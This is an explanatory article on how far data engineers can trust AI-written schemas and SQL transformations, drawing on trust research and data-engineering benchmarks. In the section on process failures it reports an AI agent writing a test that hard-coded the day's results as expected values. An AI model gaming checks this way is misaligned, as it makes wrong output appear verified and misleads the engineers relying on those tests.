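# How much should data engineers check AI-written schemas and transformations?

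## Data pipelines, AI assistants and what calibrated trust means

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data from sources, loads it into a central store and reshapes it for use. Data engineers build and maintain these pipelines, while the people who read the resulting sales reports or forecasts usually see only the output. AI systems now write part of the pipeline code, and some also run it. An engineer who receives such code can accept it, read it, test it or rewrite it. Research on how people come to rely on machines, much of it older than today's AI, provides terms for describing that choice.

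### From source tables to a revenue report

A small online shop's sales software might keep an `orders` table, with one row per order, and a `payments` table, with one row per payment. The schema is the declared structure of this data, including its tables, their columns, the type of value in each column, the relationships between tables, and keys. A primary key is a column whose value identifies a single row, such as `order_id` in `orders`. The `payments` table also has an `order_id` column, which identifies the order each payment belongs to.

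Every night a program copies both tables into a data warehouse, a database for analysis. Further code, usually in the query language SQL, then turns the copies into new tables, and engineers call each such step a transformation. The shop's owner wants revenue per day, counting only orders that someone has paid for. The transformation therefore has to join the two tables, which means matching up the rows that share an `order_id`. A first attempt might look like this:

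```sql
select orders.order_date, sum(orders.order_total) as revenue
from orders
join payments on payments.order_id = orders.order_id
group by orders.order_date
```

Suppose that two orders came in on March 3. One customer paid for order 1001, worth €100, with a €30 gift card and €70 from a bank card. Another paid for order 1002, worth €50, in one go. The join produces three rows:

| order_id | order_total | payment amount |
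|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 100 | 30 |
| 1001 | 100 | 70 |
| 1002 | 50 | 50 |

The query adds up the middle column and returns €250, but the shop took €150. This is a silent error, a fault in code that runs without an error message and returns wrong data that looks plausible, as €250 does for a day's revenue.

The mistake concerns grain, which is what one row of a table represents. A row of `orders` represents an order, but a row of the joined table represents a payment, so an order's total shouldn't be added once per payment. Kimball Group, the consultancy behind a widely used method of warehouse design, calls declaring the grain the pivotal step and puts it before choosing columns. TDWI (2026), a training and research organisation for data professionals, gives a reason that also applies to the shop: people who misunderstand a table's grain count things twice.

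Many teams manage their transformations with dbt, a tool for writing, testing and running SQL as a version-controlled project. dbt Labs (2026), which develops the tool and sells services around it, says more than 80,000 data teams use it. One of its main features is the data test, an automated assertion about a table. As dbt Labs explains in *Add data tests to your DAG*, each test is a query that searches for rows that break the assertion, and it passes if it finds none. The four built-in tests check that a column has no duplicates (`unique`), no missing values (`not_null`), only values from a given list (`accepted_values`), or only values that exist in another table (`relationships`).

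dbt Labs recommends the first two for the primary key of every table that a project builds. For the shop's report that advice does not help. The report has one row per day, its key is `order_date`, and that column has neither duplicates nor gaps, so both tests pass while the revenue figure is €100 too high. Had the engineer stored the joined rows as a table of their own and declared `order_id` its key, the `unique` test would have failed on order 1001.

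### What assistants and agents do in this work

An assistant is an AI system that proposes schemas or code to an engineer. An agent is an assistant that also runs commands and queries by itself over many steps, though vendors use "agent" for products with quite different powers. Google Cloud's *Data Engineering Agent overview* describes a system that samples up to a million records from a table, profiles them, drafts a plan and writes the pipeline code. It can also map one schema onto another, choosing a main source table for each target table and working out the joins. It cannot execute the finished pipeline, which the engineer has to review and run. Google's how-to guide, *Use the Data Engineering Agent to build and modify data pipelines*, includes a sample request close to the shop's, for a daily sales report from a table of order items. The agent infers how to group the data by looking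 at the schema and some sample rows, which is the kind of inference that went wrong above.

Other products go further. According to Databricks' *Use Genie Code for pipeline development*, Genie Code can explore data, write and run pipeline code, and fix errors from a single prompt. dbt Labs' agent, dbt Wizard, is in public preview and beta. dbt Labs' *How dbt Wizard works* describes an index of the whole project that the agent uses to look up which tables depend on a given column. The agent shows its edits line by line and asks before running dbt commands by default, though users of the command-line version can turn the prompts off. dbt Labs says business logic still needs review even when a check passes. All these descriptions come from the vendors, so they are better evidence of what the tools are meant to do than of how well they do it.

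Data engineers have adopted AI tools quickly. *2026 State of Data Engineering Survey* (Reis, 2026) reported that 82% of 1,101 respondents used them daily. A follow-up survey of 194 people, described in *AI Is Here, But The Hard Parts Haven't Changed* (Reis, 2026), found only one who used none. Both surveys drew on people who follow one writer on data engineering, so they probably overstate use across the profession. Checking seems to have received less attention. In *2026 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (dbt Labs, 2026), a survey of 363 practitioners and managers, 72% of teams prioritized AI-assisted coding, while 24% prioritized AI-assisted pipeline management, which includes testing and quality controls. dbt Labs sells tools for pipeline management, so it has a commercial interest in showing that gap.

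### Trust as a guide to reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed decades of research on trust between people and worked out how much of it applies to machines. They define trust as an attitude in which a person expects someone else or a machine to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using the output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not of its user, as Baltes, Speith and colleagues stress in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025).

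In Lee and See's model, beliefs shape trust and trust shapes intentions, but whether those intentions lead to reliance also depends on workload, effort, available time and confidence in one's own skill. An engineer who trusts an assistant may still type a two-word fix by hand because describing it would take longer, and one who distrusts it may accept its join because a report is due in an hour. Trust matters most when it is impractical to understand everything the machine does, which is nearly the case for a transformation of several hundred lines over thirty tables.

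Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity.

Trust is calibrated when it matches capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant converts text columns to dates correctly 98% of the time and writes correct joins 70% of the time. An engineer who expects about 98% of the date conversions to be correct is well calibrated on that task. She trusts the assistant too much if she expects the same of its joins, and too little if she rewrites every date conversion herself.

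Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the assistant's joins are right 90% of the time on a schema of five clearly named tables, and 50% of the time on a schema of three hundred tables with cryptic names. An engineer whose confidence falls only from 75% to 70% between the two has poor resolution.

Trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of a system. An engineer might trust dbt Wizard to add `unique` and `not_null` tests to a primary key (a sample prompt in dbt Labs' *About dbt Wizard*) but not to decide which table revenue should come from. Trust has high temporal specificity when it also keeps up with changes over time. Google Cloud tells users that its agent's behaviour changes with new releases and model upgrades, so a good record in spring is weaker evidence by autumn. The data can also change while the assistant stays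 the same. If the shop began to accept gift cards only in March, the faulty query would have given correct totals through February.

Lee and See sort the evidence for trusting a system into performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on only one of these can be volatile. A run of good joins is evidence about performance. If an engineer also knows that the tool reads the recorded dependencies between tables rather than guessing them from column names, she has evidence about process, which gives her some basis for predicting how it will handle a join she has not yet seen.

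### Misuse and disuse

Poorly calibrated trust leads to two opposite failures, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. After a navigation system malfunctioned, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this distinction to the review of AI-written code, where reviewers may approve plausible code without adequate scrutiny or reject a useful change that has sufficient evidence behind it.

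Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the target condition is. The same arithmetic applies to data tests. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 nightly loads are faulty, and that a test flags all 5 but also 5% of the sound ones. It will raise about 55 alarms, of which 50 are false. A team that has investigated ten false alarms for every real one will probably mute the test. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for how people will then perform, and leave the operator with whatever work remains.

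The evidence that Lee and See collected does not support blaming overreliance on trusting personalities. In one experiment with automation whose reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. One surprising result is weak evidence, but it gives little support to general suspicion of AI as a remedy for overreliance.

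### Why acceptance does not measure trust

Toolmakers can easily count how many of an assistant's suggestions users accept, and some studies of AI coding tools treat a high acceptance rate as a sign of trust. Baltes and colleagues object to this and point out that employees of companies with a commercial interest in adoption co-wrote some of these studies. They searched 2,670 papers published in leading software engineering conferences and journals from 2022 to 2024 and found 58 that mention trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined trust. One used an established model, Lee and See's.

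Baltes and colleagues mainly argue that acceptance is a behaviour with many causes. An engineer who accepts 90 of 100 proposed changes may trust the assistant, have a deadline, or have checked all 90. She may also be counting on the team's tests to catch mistakes. Baltes and colleagues call this shift "trust laundering", because weak trust in the code turns into stronger trust in the systems around it. The consequences of a mistake often arrive late and fall on somebody else, so the person who accepts the code may feel little risk. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. If that holds for pipelines, acceptance could be high where errors are hardest to find. Frequent use doesn't necessarily mean high acceptance, either. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) cites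 a survey of 410 developers in which even daily users accepted few initial suggestions. Baltes and colleagues do allow that acceptance can serve as a rough proxy for trust when researchers compare, say, two ways of presenting the same suggestions.

Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was deserved. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, proposes replacing a single rate with two, how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. If 84 of 100 proposed changes are sound and 16 are faulty, an engineer who accepts all the sound ones and catches 10 of the faulty ones has the same 90% acceptance rate as an engineer who accepts all the faulty ones and rejects 10 sound ones.

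Measuring the two rates requires someone who can say which changes are correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrated trust in general depends on this condition, and that it holds only in what decision theorists call small worlds, where the options and the possible states are known. In large worlds, the goals are unsettled. Pipeline work involves both. Anyone can check the data to see whether a join repeats orders. But the business has to decide whether a refund should reduce revenue on the day of the sale or on the day of the refund, and until it does, an assistant's choice cannot be right or wrong. Benk and Sokol's objection seems correct for questions like the refund one, and they accept calibration as a useful aim for well-defined problems.

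A single level of trust in "the AI" can lead an engineer to check the wrong changes. Suppose an assistant makes 100 changes, consisting of 50 date conversions, of which 49 are right, and 50 joins, of which 35 are right. An engineer who trusts it to be right 84% of the time is correct on average, but too wary of the date conversions and not wary enough of the joins. If she has time to check only 50 changes, she will look at about 8 of the 16 faulty ones by picking at random, or 15 by checking all the joins. To target her checks this way, she needs to judge, for each kind of change, how often this assistant gets it wrong and which check would expose the error.

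## How often AI-written pipelines are wrong, and in what ways

Published benchmarks give a first estimate of how often an assistant gets a given kind of change wrong. In a benchmark, researchers or vendors give an agent a fixed set of tasks, and usually a program scores the results against an answer key. Scores in data engineering have risen so quickly that a figure from early 2025 is almost no guide to current tools. The older work is still useful because researchers have since examined one benchmark's failures column by column and recorded the cause of each.

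### ELT-Bench and its audit

*ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) was the first test of whether agents could build whole extract, load, transform (ELT) pipelines. Each of its 100 tasks starts with a project folder that holds connection details, tool documentation, the schemas of the source tables and a written description of every column the finished tables should have. The agent has to copy data from databases, files and web services into a warehouse, then write dbt transformations that build the target tables, which total 203 across all tasks. A table counts as correct only if its columns match the reference version. The best agent in the original test, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the loading stage in 57% of tasks and built 3.9% of the tables correctly.

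A year later, *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of Sonnet 3.5. It kept SWE-Agent, one of the original harnesses (software that lets a model run commands and see the results). Loading success rose from 37% to 96% of tasks, and the share of correct tables rose from 1% to 22.7% (46 of 203).

That still looked low to them, since the best systems for turning single questions into SQL scored above 81% on their own benchmarks, so they audited the answer key. In 81 tasks the agent had produced tables that the scoring program rejected, with 660 mismatched columns between them. For each column, a second AI agent looked for SQL that would reproduce the reference values, and it succeeded for 630 of the 660. A data engineer then read all the reports and assigned each column a cause:

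| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share of 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: flawed SQL logic | 221 | 33.5% |
| Agent: wrong type of join | 157 | 23.8% |
| Agent: wrong source table or column | 38 | 5.8% |
| Agent: missing domain knowledge | 16 | 2.4% |
| Agent: keys or missing values handled wrongly | 10 | 1.5% |
| Benchmark: correct output marked wrong | 156 | 23.6% |
| Benchmark: ambiguous column description | 32 | 4.8% |
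| Benchmark: faulty reference values | 30 | 4.5% |

A third of the apparent errors were therefore faults in the benchmark. For a column described as a country's growth rate, the agent returned 0.0441 for Aruba, while the answer key had 4.41, the same rate as a percentage. Another column was supposed to flag posts by "the most influential user" of a website. Its reference values made sense only if that meant a user with a reputation score of exactly 995, though about 300 users had higher scores. Such faults are easy to introduce. Jin and colleagues illustrate their method with a column that should be 1 for directors of "at least 10" films in a certain period, but the query printed beneath it tests for more than 10.

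Zanoli and colleagues corrected the scoring program and removed the 30 columns that had faulty reference values, on which human engineers could not agree either. The same agent's score rose to 32.5%, or 66 of 203 tables. This score may still be somewhat too low, because when three engineers looked at 15 of the columns that still counted as mismatches, the majority judged 7 of them equivalent to the reference.

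Roughly four in five columns matched, but most of the tables were still wrong. A typical faulty table had about eleven columns, about three of them wrong. An engineer who checks three columns of such a table at random has about a one in three chance of picking only correct ones and missing the problem, even if she judges each column correctly.

### The mistakes in the SQL

Flawed logic and wrong joins account for 378 of the agent's 442 errors, or 86%. (Zanoli and colleagues give 57.3% in their discussion, but that is the share of all 660 mismatches.)

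Mistakes with join types usually change which rows appear in the result. An inner join keeps only rows that have a match in both tables. If the owner of the online shop asks for the number of orders per customer, and the agent uses an inner join between customers and orders, the report omits customers who have never ordered, when it should list them with a zero. A full outer join keeps unmatched rows from both tables, so it can add rows that don't belong in the result.

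Flawed logic is a broader category that includes wrong formulas and inverted conditions. The agent repeatedly mishandled ties. When asked for the film with the highest replacement cost, it sorted the films and kept the first row, which returns an arbitrary film if several share the top value. Other errors came from assumptions about data the agent could have inspected. For example, it filtered for "USA" on a column that contained "United States".

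Zanoli and colleagues conclude that agents generally understood what to compute but failed at constructing the SQL. That seems to give the agents too much credit for understanding. An agent that picks the wrong join may have misread the request rather than misused SQL, because whether to keep customers without orders depends on what the report is for.

The table also doesn't show how often an agent's joins are wrong. It gives the share of errors that involved a join type, but nobody counted how many columns needed a join. Because the table counts columns, one bad join that spoils six of them appears six times. The table is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for faults than for estimating how likely they are.

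### Recent scores

The most relevant current test for teams that use dbt is probably data-eng-bench, which the warehouse vendor Snowflake developed with Bespoke Labs and released in August 2026. All 103 tasks use one simulated retail warehouse with 579 source tables and roughly 8,000 columns. The agent builds new transformations in 84 tasks and repairs a subtly broken one in the other 19. Many of the business rules come from areas such as inventory costing and revenue recognition, where the result depends on the order of events and on edge cases. The agent gets credit for a task only if the finished tables pass every assertion in a hidden set of 10 to 50. Snowflake rates 3 tasks as easy and 53 as hard or very hard in its documentation, *data-eng-bench*.

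Snowflake ran each combination of model and harness three times on every task:

| Model | Harness | Solved per attempt | Solved on all three attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Snowflake CoCo | 73.8% | 64.1% | $0.76 |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 69.6% | 60.2% | $2.96 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Snowflake CoCo | 64.1% | 55.3% | $0.36 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Codex | 60.5% | 49.5% | $0.54 |
| Sonnet 5 | Snowflake CoCo | 56.6% | 40.8% | $0.66 |
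| Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 56.6% | 40.8% | $1.53 |

Snowflake sells CoCo, the harness that comes out ahead, and presents the results as a reason to use it. The results support CoCo more strongly on cost than on quality. CoCo leads Claude Code by about four tasks out of 103 with Opus 5 and has no lead with Sonnet 5. The choice of model made a 17-point difference.

ADE-bench is an older public test of the same kind of work, built by Stancil and others with support from dbt Labs (*Building a better data agent benchmark*). Each task gives the agent a copy of a dbt project and its database, often deliberately broken by a script, and then compares the resulting tables with an answer key. Paradime (2026), which sells an agent for dbt work, reported in April that its product had solved 38 of 43 tasks (88%), against 17 (40%) for a plain Claude Code baseline. That gap is hard to reconcile with Snowflake's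 comparison, in which changing the harness raised no model's score by more than about four points. Differences between the underlying models may explain part of the gap, and so may tuning an agent to a test whose tasks are public.

In *DataClawEval*, Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the technology company Tencent reconstructed 100 assignments from production code by professional data engineers, spread over five database and processing engines. Of 16 models, the best scored 74.9 out of 100. The score includes marks for how the agent worked, such as whether it inspected the schemas and checked its own output, so it is not the share of tasks solved. No model came first on every engine, so a team that runs one engine learns little from the overall ranking.

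Meng and colleagues also took an unusual precaution with their test data. Experts altered the correct code for each task so that it still ran but did something different, and the team revised the input tables until the altered code produced a different result. Without this step, faulty code can produce the correct output by luck, as the shop's revenue query would on any sample in which every order had a single payment.

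### Failing the same task again

Snowflake's figures for three attempts imply that an agent's chance of success differs a great deal between tasks, with some that it solves nearly every time and others that it nearly always fails. If Opus 5 with CoCo had the same 73.8% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would solve a given task three times in a row with probability 0.738³, or about 40%. Snowflake measured 64.1%. The same pattern holds for the other combinations in the table. For Sonnet 5, equal and independent odds would give 18%, and Snowflake measured 40.8%.

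The percentages imply that about 228 of the 309 attempts (three at each of 103 tasks) succeeded. The 66 tasks that the agent solved every time account for 198 of these successes, leaving 30 among the other 37 tasks, each of which it solved at most twice. Depending on how those 30 were distributed, the agent failed between 7 and 22 tasks on all three attempts. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, there would be about two such tasks on average. After one failed attempt at a task, another attempt fails between 63% and 81% of the time, compared with 26% if attempts were independent.

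If an engineer runs the agent twice and the two tables match, that is weak evidence that the result is right, because an agent that misreads a business rule on its first attempt will quite possibly misread it on the second. Two failed attempts need not contain the same mistake, though, and Snowflake has not published how often they do. Disagreement is more useful, because if two runs return materially different numbers for the same well-defined request, at least one is wrong.

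### Wrong results from code that runs

Few of these failures produce an error message. The clearest figures come from tests in which agents answer questions about data. Answering questions is a different task from building pipelines, but it involves much of the same work of finding tables, choosing columns and joining them.

*The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) tested 28 models on 201 questions that employees of ClickHouse, a database company, had asked an internal analytics agent. ClickHouse rebuilt the relevant part of its warehouse with invented data for the test. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 76.6% of the questions correctly. Only four models had any failures caused by code that would not run, and such errors exceeded 2% of failures for only one of them. For every model with a substantial number of failures, the main cause was a wrong plan, which accounted for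 53% to 82% of the total. Fable 5.1 had relatively few wrong plans and a larger share of failures (28%) from using the wrong data, which Brown attributes to choosing the wrong field or grain.

The 76.6% score could be too high or too low because of how ClickHouse built the test. The original questions had no verified answers, so ClickHouse had models from three companies solve each one and accepted any result that at least two of them reached. All three agreed on just over half of the final questions. Brown says ClickHouse does not know how often the models agreed on a wrong answer. When they did, a model with the right answer lost a point. But ClickHouse also dropped 39 questions on which all three models differed. These were probably among the hardest or vaguest, so the published scores may be higher than the same models would get on everything employees ask.

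In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted silent errors by running an existing data analysis agent, DS-STAR, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks and examining the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of these (69.8%), the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. In one run, it had to place two top-five rankings side by side, but it joined them without specifying which rows matched and returned all 25 combinations. In another, an inner join dropped a whole year of data. The most common silent error was the wrong scope or selection of data. The study used only one model, the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Stronger models would probably fail less often overall, but ClickHouse's results suggest that an even larger share of their failures would be silent.

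Agents run their own code and fix whatever raises an error, so most of the faults that reach an engineer don't raise one. She can therefore learn almost nothing about whether the code is correct from seeing that it ran.

### How the request changes the errors

The benchmarks seem to disagree about what agents are bad at. Zanoli and colleagues blame the construction of the SQL, while Brown blames planning.

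Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much each task left for the agent to decide. In ELT-Bench, the agent receives a description of every column it has to produce, so most of the planning is already done. An employee who types a question into ClickHouse's agent hasn't said which tables to use or how to connect them. While writing tasks for ADE-bench, Stancil found that the wording of a request often affected its difficulty more than the type of problem did. Agents could solve very hard problems with plenty of direction and sometimes struggled with simple ones when the instructions were vague. With vague instructions, they also tended to make unnecessary changes, often after finding the intended fault.

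Hex, which sells an analytics agent, designed its August 2026 benchmark around vague requests. Hex's *Introducing DataBench* describes 100 tasks at a fictional office-supplies company with a realistically untidy history. A request as plain as the trend in order volume and booked value involves at least four decisions that the person asking has not mentioned:

- whether to date an order by when the customer placed it or by when it reached the warehouse
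- whether to include cancelled orders, which this company does by convention
- whether to merge two labels for the same sales channel, left over from a renaming
- which of five columns that could all pass for revenue the finance team means by "booked"

A wrong choice on any of these produces no error, only a different number.

The models did better on such problems than Hex expected. In 31 of 32 runs, they identified on their own that the renamed channel had caused an apparent collapse in mobile orders. They scored 75% on questions with a definite answer, 66% on open-ended requests, and 54% on tasks where the obvious answer was plausible but wrong. In one of these last tasks, two billing systems disagreed about which customers were behind on their payments, and the most readily available evidence supported calling all of them. Only Opus 5 found out, from a separate ledger, that most had already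 paid.

Higher effort settings did not reliably improve scores. In a podcast on the benchmark, dbt Labs (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored around 70% on low effort, about 87% on high and around 70% again on maximum. Hex re-graded every run by hand to rule out a scoring fault, and found that the model sometimes abandoned a correct simple answer after further reasoning. Claude Fable 5 was the exception and improved steadily with effort, to 85%. An AI judge scored the runs from written instructions, which is a less strict standard than comparing tables, although three runs of the judge agreed 96% of the time. An agent's work is therefore not more likely to be correct just because it is long and looks thorough.

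Stancil found that even with precise requests, agents handled faults that lay entirely in the code well but had more trouble when the fault was in the data, such as a bad value that broke a join or a few impossibly large numbers. They had to query the tables to find data faults, but often started from the code instead.

### Failures of process

The newest models may make fewer errors. In November 2026 dbt Labs published *Have dbt skills been bitter lesson'd?*, a small trial by Noonan of agents on a dbt project about Formula 1 racing, with 22 runs of up to 12 tickets each. It tested whether agents still benefit from "skills", files of written guidance on how to work with dbt. Of 19 runs with Claude 5.5 models, 12 passed every check. Without skills, each of these models passed at least 92% of the checks. Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the 32.5% on ELT-Bench-Verified, passed 38% of the checks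 without skills and 17% when it had to read them first. The error rates in the audit are therefore almost certainly too high for current models, though the kinds of error may well persist.

The variation between runs was larger than any effect of the skills. Sonnet 5.5 scored 61%, 100% and 67% in three runs on the same tickets with skills available. A team that had tried it only once might have concluded that it was flawless or that it failed a third of the time.

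According to Noonan, most of the failures came from poor process rather than ignorance of dbt. In some runs the agent ignored definitions it had been given, or tried and failed to make a backup. In one it wrote a test that hard-coded that day's results as the expected values. Such a test passes at first, even if the results are wrong, and then fails when new data legitimately changes them. Other runs set a poor lookback window, which determines how many days of recent data a nightly job reprocesses to catch late arrivals. If the shop's window is two days and a payment arrives three days late, revenue for the day it belongs to stays too low permanently. A check on the day of the change will catch this only if it includes a late payment.

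Noonan works for dbt Labs, which sells tools for managing this kind of process, so the emphasis suits the company. But dbt Labs also wrote the skills that made little difference. Noonan does not call the trial conclusive, and 22 runs spread over several models and setups are too few to be conclusive.

### What a team can infer about its own warehouse

These scores are not estimates of how often an agent will be wrong at a particular company, and it is unclear whether the error rate there would be higher or lower than the scores suggest.

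dbt Labs' *What data agent benchmarks do and don't tell us* argues that sandbox tests may greatly understate what agents can do. A deployed agent can read the team's old code changes, chat threads and documentation, and can keep notes on past mistakes, which most benchmarks would treat as cheating. Stancil makes a similar point about business context, and concludes that any synthetic test of analytics agents will be incomplete. Both arguments are reasonable, and both suit companies that sell ways of supplying context. They also assume that the context is written down, and an agent can't look up a definition of revenue that only one colleague knows.

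Benchmark scores probably overstate how well models do on real work for other reasons too. A benchmark task has a predetermined right answer and is meant to include the information needed to reach it, while a real ticket may have neither. Models may also have seen public test material in training, which isn't true of a company's private tables. Brown gave models the first 60% of questions from Spider, a public benchmark, and asked them to complete the rest. The model that had memorised the most reproduced the missing text almost word for word, while no model did better than chance on ClickHouse's unpublished questions. The same problem may affect Jin and colleagues' results, because 78 of their 100 databases came from BIRD, another public benchmark.

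Brown advises teams to run the test on their own warehouses, and ClickHouse has published its code for doing so. Stancil likewise suggests that teams replace ADE-bench's tasks with their own. A team could start with tickets its engineers have already solved and whose results people have since relied on, give an agent the original wording in a copy of the project, and compare its tables with the engineers'.

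Even a small number of tickets can give a useful, if rough, estimate of how often an agent succeeds. If an agent solves 24 of 30 tickets, and those tickets are a fair sample of the team's work, its true success rate is probably between 63% and 90%. That range is narrow enough to rule out an agent that is wrong half the time, but far too wide to choose between two harnesses that differ by four points. Thirty tickets are also too few to estimate the success rate well for any one kind of change, since only six or seven may involve a difficult join. Running each ticket three times would show how much the agent's results vary between runs, but it would improve the estimate of the success rate much less than adding 60 new tickets would, because failures cluster on the same tasks.

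## Proposed schemas and definitions: what data can confirm and what people must decide

Outside benchmarks such as ELT-Bench, an engineer may ask an assistant to design the tables as well as build them, and every transformation that later reads them inherits any mistakes in the design. Suppose an assistant has looked at six months of the online shop's data and proposes this schema:

```sql
create table customers (
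  customer_id  integer primary key,
  email        varchar not null unique,
  city         varchar
);
create table orders (
  order_id     integer primary key,
  customer_id  integer not null references customers,
  order_date   date not null,
  order_total  decimal(10,2) not null
);
create table shipments (
  order_id     integer primary key references orders,
  postcode     integer not null,
  shipped_at   timestamp not null,
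  delivered_at timestamp
);
```

A `references` clause declares a foreign key, a column whose values must all exist as keys in another table. These few lines contain more than a dozen claims about the shop. An engineer can test many of them with a query, but a query can only disprove a claim. If it finds no counterexample, the claim fits the data so far. Whether it will continue to fit depends on the shop's plans and on future data.

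### Grain and keys

The assistant made `order_id` the primary key of `shipments`, which limits each order to one shipment. The engineer can run a `unique` test on `order_id` in the source data to look for orders with more than one.

She should run this on the whole table. Suppose the shop has a million shipment records, and 10,000 orders went out in two parcels each. A random 1% sample of the rows has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both parcels of a given order, so on average it includes one such pair. There is a 37% chance that it includes none, which would make `order_id` look unique.

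Even a column that is unique in the whole table may not be a key. In *Advancing the Discovery of Unique Column Combinations*, Abedjan and Naumann (2011) point out that a program can establish exactly whether a column is unique in the current rows, but only a human expert can "promote" it to a key. Columns can be unique by coincidence, whereas a key is a rule that somebody has deliberately set. In their four-row example table, first name and phone number together identify every person, but they would stop doing so if a second Max moved into the same household. Similarly, the shop's `email` column is unique until a couple shares an email address, and `order_id` is unique in `shipments` until the shop opens a second warehouse and starts splitting orders.

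Such coincidences are common. *Holistic primary key and foreign key detection* (Jiang and Naumann, 2019) reports that tables with only tens of columns can easily yield hundreds or thousands of unique column combinations and apparent relationships. The paper's program chooses among the candidates with rules of thumb, favouring short values, columns near the left edge and names that end in "id" or "key". It found 88% of primary keys on average. In *Scalable Join Inference for Large Context Graphs* (2026), a test of another detection program, most of the false keys had key-like names or were highly unique. An assistant that justifies a key by its name and uniqueness is therefore citing traits that false keys often share. Asking whoever runs the warehouse whether an order can ever leave in two parcels would be more useful.

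### Types and missing values

The assistant declared `postcode` an integer. A Canadian postcode such as K1A 0B1 shows that this is wrong, because it won't convert. The Dresden postcode 01067 is more dangerous, because it converts to 1067 without an error. An engineer can catch this by converting each value to the proposed type and back to text, then comparing the result with the original. But if the shop has so far delivered only within Austria, where no postcode starts with a zero, every value will pass. The type will fail on the first order from Dresden, and whoever is planning the expansion is the person who knows that such orders are coming.

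For a `not null` column, the engineer can count missing values and placeholders such as empty text or "N/A", which satisfy the constraint but supply no information. If 1,000 orders all have a `customer_id`, the true share without one is probably below 0.3%, as long as future orders resemble past ones, which they won't if the shop introduces guest checkout.

The engineer also has to know what a missing value means. An empty `delivered_at` could mean that the parcel is still on its way, that the carrier lost it, or that the carrier doesn't report deliveries. A report on average delivery time that skips the empty rows will leave out the lost parcels. Zanoli and colleagues found that conventions for missing values sometimes differed between columns of the same database, so an assistant can't safely assume that one column's rule applies to another.

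### Relationships between tables

Orphaned rows, such as shipments whose `order_id` doesn't appear in `orders`, show that a foreign key doesn't hold as a strict rule, but the two tables may still be related. For example, the shop may have deleted the order at a customer's request, or the order may have arrived after the nightly copy. In both cases, somebody has to decide whether the pipeline should reject the row, hold it back or let it through.

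Finding no orphans is weak evidence for a proposed foreign key. If the shop has 5,000 customers and 4,000 orders, both numbered from 1, every order number is also a valid customer number. Jiang and Naumann give an example from stock trading in which all the trade numbers happen to match company numbers.

Language models can rule out many such coincidences by using the meanings of table and column names. *LLM-FK* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks candidate pairs of columns for foreign keys and then resolves conflicts across the whole schema. On five public databases, it had an F1 score between 0.93 and 1.00. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed keys that are correct with the share of correct keys found. When table and column names were hidden, the scores were between 0.53 and 0.92, with the largest fall (from 0.94 to 0.53) on a manufacturing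 database. Results for a warehouse with columns called `ref_2` and `cd_x` will probably be closer to the second range.

### History

The proposed schema has room for only one city per customer. To handle a customer's move from Lyon to Paris, the shop can overwrite the old value, keep a dated row for each version of the customer, or copy the city onto each order at the time of sale. An engineer can compare the nightly copies to confirm that cities change, but she can't learn from them whether "sales by city in 2025" should use where customers lived then or where they live now.

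If the shop keeps dated versions, `customer_id` is no longer unique in `customers`, so the grain and the primary key have to change. A transformation that joins orders to customers on `customer_id` alone would then repeat the orders of everyone who has moved and overstate revenue in the same way as the €250 query. The shop also can't easily postpone deciding whether to keep dated versions, because it can't recover old addresses it didn't store.

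### Schemas that models design from a description

Studies of schema generation suggest that much of the difficulty comes from what the request leaves out. In *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*, Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five models written requirements for 757 databases and compared the resulting schemas with the reference designs. The best F1 scores were 0.60 for tables, 0.26 for foreign keys, and 0.25 for correctly specifying both a column's type and whether it allows missing values.

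In another experiment, one model described an existing schema in words and a second model rebuilt the schema from that description. On one collection of schemas, the rebuilt foreign keys had an F1 score of 0.23 when the description was a short summary, and 0.91 when the first model had instructions to list every column, key and relationship.

A foreign key counted as correct only if the names of both tables and all the columns matched the reference, so a model that called a table `clients` instead of `customers` got no credit for any relationship involving that table. Neither result therefore means that three quarters of the foreign keys in an assistant's design are wrong. The detailed descriptions supplied the table and column names, which probably explains part of the improvement. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that several designs can satisfy the same requirements. Their results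 still support spelling out keys, types and relationships in the request. The researchers also advise engineers to check inferred relationships against what the application needs, because a model can infer a plausible link that nobody intended.

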